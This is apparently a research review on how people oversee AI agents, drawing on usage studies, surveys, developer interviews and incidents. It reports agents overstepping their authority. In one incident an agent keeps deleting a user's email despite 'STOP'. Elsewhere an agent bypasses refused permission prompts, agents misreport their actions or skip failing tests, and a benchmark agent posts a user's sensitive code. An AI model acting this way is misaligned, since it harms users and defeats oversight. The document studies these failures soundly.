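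Guo and colleagues trained models to predict when a user would step in, then built an agent that asked for help only at the predicted moments. In tests on recorded tasks, the models identified only 22% of the points where users had stepped in. Even so, the 16 people who tried the new agent rated it about 37% higher on average than participants had rated the original. But the models learn when people usually step in, which may not be when they should. If users often overlook wrong dates, an agent designed around their habits would rarely ask them about dates.

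### Email, shopping and other everyday tasks

Very few records show how people supervise an agent that sends email or spends money. Of the tasks that Guo and colleagues' participants chose, 58% were searches for information. About 5% involved products or services, 3% writing something such as a post or an email, and 2% planning or scheduling.

Many people delegate shopping and email tasks to agents. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) studied Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in agent, from July to October 2025. In a sample of 100,000 people who had used the agent, shopping accounted for 10% of requests, and about 11% involved email sites. Over half of all requests were for personal use. The study describes what people delegated and leaves for later work the question of how much supervision high-stakes tasks need.

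The product's design also limits what such records could show. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents' technical and safety features, Comet works on its own once it has started, unlike ChatGPT's agent. A Comet user may therefore have approved nothing because the agent never asked for approval.

Other large records are also biased toward programming. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) covers use of Codex, which OpenAI originally designed for software development. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) notes that existing studies mostly cover American platforms, so they may not represent users elsewhere.

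Anthropic's autonomy study also covers agents that other companies build on its models, though almost half of these agents' actions are in software engineering. Claude labelled 87% of actions on the simplest tasks as having some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. People seem to be less involved in complex work, perhaps because approving every step of a long task is impractical. Both percentages are upper limits because Claude sometimes labelled actions as having human involvement when they had none.

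Only 0.8% of these actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Programmers can often test an agent's code and undo a bad change before anyone else sees it, so letting the agent run and stepping in later may be reasonable for them. If the consultant supervises her email agent the same way, she may not step in until after a bad email has been sent.

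## Interviews, surveys and incident reports

Usage records seldom show why someone checked an agent's work or accepted it without checking. When researchers ask, people judge the same agent quite differently depending on whether it gives them information or takes the final step for them.

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a person's own computer and can send email, change files and run commands. All the students had used ChatGPT, but none had used an agent with such wide powers. Each did five tasks with made-up documents and a test email account, then rated the agent from 1 to 5:

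| Task | Privacy risk | Stakes | Reversible | Success | Trust | Wish to be asked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline | Low | Low | Yes | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | Moderate | No | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internships | Low | Moderate | Yes | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan two days | Low | Low | Yes | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
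| Check an assignment before submission | Moderate | High | No | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The assignment check had the same privacy risk as the email and higher stakes, yet students trusted the agent almost as much with the check as with finding a deadline. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that high stakes alone don't lower trust, and suggest that people become wary when an action, like the email, is irreversible and visible to others.

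A simpler explanation is that the agent was in effect a chat assistant in the assignment check, since it only named the right file and the student still had to submit it, whereas with the email it took the last step itself. The study can't separate these explanations. The email task also had the lowest success rating, so some of the lost trust may reflect a poorer result.

### Regret about an adequate email

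All 20 students named the lack of a confirmation step as the riskiest part of the email task, although most thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", meaning that the user accepts the result but wishes the agent had asked before acting. Eight students had a milder version of this reaction in the planning task, when they were surprised to find that the agent had saved a file in their folder.

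The agent may not have overstepped its authority by sending the email, since the task was to write and send it. One student acknowledged having "prompted OpenClaw to send the email once written" but still thought it should have waited for a review. The students seem to have wanted to check the email before it was sent, though their instructions didn't mention this. Because people can feel that an agent went too far even when it did what they asked, complaints are a poor measure of how often agents disobey.

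Afterwards, 18 of the 20 students rated OpenClaw riskier than an ordinary chatbot, and 14 rated it more capable. But the researchers planted no errors and offered no preview, so the study can't show whether these students would have read a preview carefully.

### Stated limits and actual behavior

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI. Each considered nine of 45 everyday tasks and said how much of each they would want an AI to do if it could do the whole task. They chose "the entire amount" in 15% of answers and "none" in 16%.

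Communication was the category they most often wanted to hand over completely (25%), followed by travel (21%). Mental health and emotional support came last, at 10%. The result for communication seems to conflict with the students' unease about email, but the survey asked people to imagine an AI that could already do the job, while the students had just watched a real email go out that they hadn't read. The communication category also covered five tasks, which may have worried people less than writing to a professor.

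People who trusted the AI more wanted to delegate more to it. Each extra point of trust on a five-point scale went with 0.47 points more desired automation, also on a five-point scale. Concern about privacy made no detectable difference after the researchers accounted for trust and other factors. These results fit the earlier argument that trust matters most when people decide whether to delegate at all. But respondents rated their trust and desired automation in the same questionnaire, and some may have tried to keep their answers consistent.

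The survey also asked people to describe in their own words how the AI should do each task. Only 8.8% of the usable descriptions explicitly kept a right to review, approve or decide, such as one that wanted the AI to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". By contrast, students in Pochampally and colleagues' study agreed strongly (4.60 out of 5) when asked to rate the statement that they preferred to approve important actions. Perhaps people endorse approval when a researcher mentions it but seldom think to ask for it.

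These stated limits are hard to compare with usage records. Few survey respondents wanted to hand over an entire task, for example, while a quarter of Claude Code sessions started with permission checks off. The survey and the sessions involved different people doing different work, and programmers can undo most of an agent's changes.

Yan's simulated day gives a fairer comparison because it followed the same people. Most of the rules participants wrote required the agent to ask them first, yet they later approved more than half of all the actions that went beyond the task.

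### What programmers say they check

Programmers have more experience of supervising agents than most people. *Let the Agent Do It?* combined interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. Respondents could choose several answers, and 107 of them answered the questions about permissions and oversight:

| What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|
| They review the agent's changes by hand | 74% |
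| They check its trace, logs or reasoning | 67% |
| They read permission requests carefully | 48% |
| They sometimes shorten or skip their review of its reasoning | 42% |
| They let the agent run with little monitoring | 40% |
| They skim permission requests | 34% |
| They have become less careful about requests over time | 34% |
| They approve requests by default | 21% |

About 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain special privileges, which is sensible because those errors do more harm. Time pressure makes people less careful. One interviewee with three hours to deliver something decided, "I'm not going to read anything." Another worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike and "I stopped caring".

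Answers like these depend on the wording of the question. In the same survey, 70% said they pay close attention to permissions, but only 48% said they read requests carefully. Even 48% may be an overestimate. Only 13.6% of the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment refused a dangerous command, and more would probably have refused if nearly half had been reading carefully. However, the testers were not the people surveyed, and some careful readers may not have recognized the danger.

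Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025, 12 of them at the researchers' company, Microsoft. The developers set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent and reviewed the result, but they rarely watched the agent work. By contrast, 10 of the 12 people whom Pu and colleagues interviewed said they often watch. The developers may have had less need to watch because they broke their work into small tasks that the agent finished quickly.

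The developers discussed reviewing the result more than any other form of oversight, and they had developed shortcuts for it. Many judged the work by the agent's plan, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents often skip planned steps. Developers also took passing tests as proof that the code was right, although tests miss many of the errors that coding agents make. Others glanced over the changes and the agent's explanation for anything odd, which is unlikely to reveal an error that looks normal.

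Developers also trusted the agent more when they didn't know the subject. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." Skipping a check can be reasonable when the developer is unlikely to recognize a mistake. But being unable to read the code doesn't make it more likely to be right, or make an error less harmful.

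The same developers could be strict when they thought it mattered. One who worked on software that other teams depended on read and approved every line, because colleagues would expect an explanation of how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Interviews are a good way to learn such reasons, but they can't show how often the strict reviewer missed an error, or whether he or she read every line even on busy days.

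### A right answer from a wrong method

Users who carefully review an agent's result can still miss an error in how the agent produced it. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary scientific tasks.

In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It used a single fly to represent the whole group, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those across the group. By chance, that fly moved at about the average speed, so the agent's answer fell within the accepted range and the scientists at first thought it had succeeded.

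If ten flies average 12 millimeters a second and the agent happens to pick one that moves at 12, its answer is right, but on the next recording it could pick one that moves at 5. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps. They could reject the result, but a laboratory that checked only final numbers might have used the same agent on data whose answer nobody knew.

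Passi and Singh argue that a user needs four things to oversee an agent: knowledge of what it does badly, a way to see what it is doing, control over what it may do, and the chance to intervene in time. The consultant would need to know that her agent sometimes uses old quotations, and be able to see which document it opened, restrict the agent to the current price list, and stop the email before it is sent.

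More information doesn't necessarily help a user observe the agent. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents answered a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, far more than anyone would read to check an answer that named two cities.

They conclude that the companies that build agents and the organizations that use them should share oversight, for example by keeping usable records and giving reviewers time and authority. The fruit fly case supports the need for records, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary users, because these scientists were testing the agent and so had good reason to examine its steps. Samir Passi also co-wrote the study of 17 developers, so the two works are not entirely independent.

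### The failures users report

To find out what goes wrong outside laboratories, Mittal and colleagues searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents. A language model identified 6,623 failures in 4,367 of the posts, and the researchers sorted them into 23 types in seven groups:

| Group | Share of reported failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resource failure | 29.0% | The agent keeps running without making progress |
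| Adherence failure | 26.8% | It departs from a plan the user approved |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | It reports an action it never took |
| Autonomy boundary failure | 15.7% | It does something consequential without asking |
| Social norm violation | 6.8% | It sounds more certain than it should |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | It reveals a customer's details to someone else |
| Deceptive optimization | 1.9% | It skips failing tests so that the rest pass |

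These figures are shares of complaints, mostly from programmers, and people are more likely to post about something dramatic or infuriating. Users easily notice when an agent runs all night for nothing, but they may never post about less obvious errors, such as an agent taking a price from an old quotation.

The 73 experienced users who then judged these failures rated bypassing a security control as the most serious, at 4.24 out of 5. They rated asking for permission too often at only 1.93. People evidently don't much mind an unnecessary question on its own, but a rating of one scenario can't measure the burden of answering hundreds.

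Participants who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than those who thought it plausible but had not experienced it. They were also more willing to delegate again, perhaps because they had learned that most failures are fixable. But everyone in the study was still a frequent user, so it missed people who had given up on agents after a severe failure. Participants could also report only the failures they noticed. Five of 17 said an agent had bypassed a security control, but this may also have happened to some of the other 12 without their knowledge.

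One participant asked an agent for a small fix to some code, and it made other changes too. The participant found them with a tool that lists every altered line, discarded the agent's changes and redid the fix by hand. The participant rated the failure as only slightly serious, but now always checks the list of changes "rather than trusting the agent's summary". This is among the least harmful kinds of overreach, because the programmer could see every change and easily undo it.

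Participants most often proposed better instructions as a long-term change, but an instruction is a weak safeguard if the agent can lose or ignore it.

### An instruction that disappeared

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, asked OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she said so, but it started deleting her email. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, she explained that the inbox was so large that the agent had to compact its history (shorten its record of the conversation to make room) and lost her instruction in the process.

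Yue noticed because the agent was listing its commands in a chat on her phone. One command was meant to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of messages to keep. Between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m., she asked what it was doing, told it not to, and then wrote "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent carried on. She ran to the computer it was working on. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that she ended every process on the machine.

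The agent had by then deleted hundreds of emails, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents. She may have been able to recover them, since Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, but it is unclear whether she did.

Yue had set a sensible limit, was watching, and objected within minutes, so this was not a simple case of overreliance. Her mistake was to expect the agent to behave as it had before. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that it had worked well for weeks on a test inbox. In Futurism's *Safety Last*, she calls the episode a "rookie mistake" and says she "got overconfident". Those weeks were real evidence of how the agent handled a small inbox, but little evidence of how it would handle one large enough to trigger compaction.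 The consultant's 120 clean audits would have the same weakness if she did them all on short email threads and then gave the agent a thread with 200 messages.

The case also shows the difference between an instruction and a permission. The agent had to remember the instruction "Don't act until I tell you." If Yue had given it permission to read her mail but not to delete any, forgetting the instruction would have done no harm.

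Permission prompts are firmer, but they don't always make clear what the user meant. One programmer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* was fixing a fault with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and had set it to ask before acting. The programmer refused several requests. After a while the agent stopped asking but kept working, so the programmer realized it had found another way to proceed. That way may have been permitted, and the study reports no damage, but the programmer couldn't tell whether the agent was still respecting the refusals.

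Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. No permission system would have blocked this, since the user had allowed the access. The study doesn't report how the user found the changes or whether they were easy to reverse. Both accounts rely on the programmers' memories, without logs to confirm them.

Incidents like these prove that a failure can happen and often show how. They can't show how common it is, because nobody counts the times an agent tidied an inbox correctly. They also overrepresent visible failures. Yue's story spread partly because the failure was dramatic and happened to an expert in AI safety, while a user whose agent quietly archived three important messages might not report it.

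### How often agents exceed their authority

Researchers can measure how often agents exceed their instructions by giving many agents the same tasks. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 44 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions and developed them into 286 simulated tasks. For each task, they specified what the user asked for, what would count as finishing it, and which actions would exceed the agent's authority.

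In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult an online forum. The agent posts some of the user's sensitive code on the forum from the user's account, then reports the correct fix. A user who read only the report would see a successful result.

The researchers tested four AI models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three kinds of agent software, for 6,864 runs (286 × 4 × 2 × 3). Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination to 26.6% for the worst, and more reasoning made almost no difference overall. The rate was nearly the same, 19.1%, among runs that completed the task, so completing the task did not indicate that the agent had stayed within its authority.

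In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often when the pressure came from ordinary circumstances (23.5% of runs) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%). A user who worries only about hackers would therefore overlook the ordinary situations in which agents overstep.

The test doesn't establish how often agents exceed their authority in everyday use, although Zhang and colleagues write that someone who delegates five tasks can expect it to happen in one. They built every task around a known way of going too far, included something that might push the agent towards it, and blocked nothing. Everyday tasks probably create fewer such situations. The researchers also acknowledge that the 44 original cases, which came from public sources, may reflect which failures people publicize. On the other hand, the test counted only the violations that the researchers had listed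 in advance, and each run lasted at most five minutes. Longer tasks could give agents more chances to overstep.

The comparisons within the test are more useful than the overall rate. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. The difference remained after adjustment for model, software, reasoning effort and task subject. Asking may not fully explain the difference, since agents may be more likely to ask when the limits are already clear to them. Agents asked in only 31.8% of runs. *DelegationBench* (2026) found that models ask less often when acting than their own judgments suggest they should.

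Zhang and colleagues used a simulated user that never got tired or rushed and refused every proposal that went too far. Yan's participants approved many such proposals, so an agent that asks more often would probably protect real people less than it protected the simulated user.
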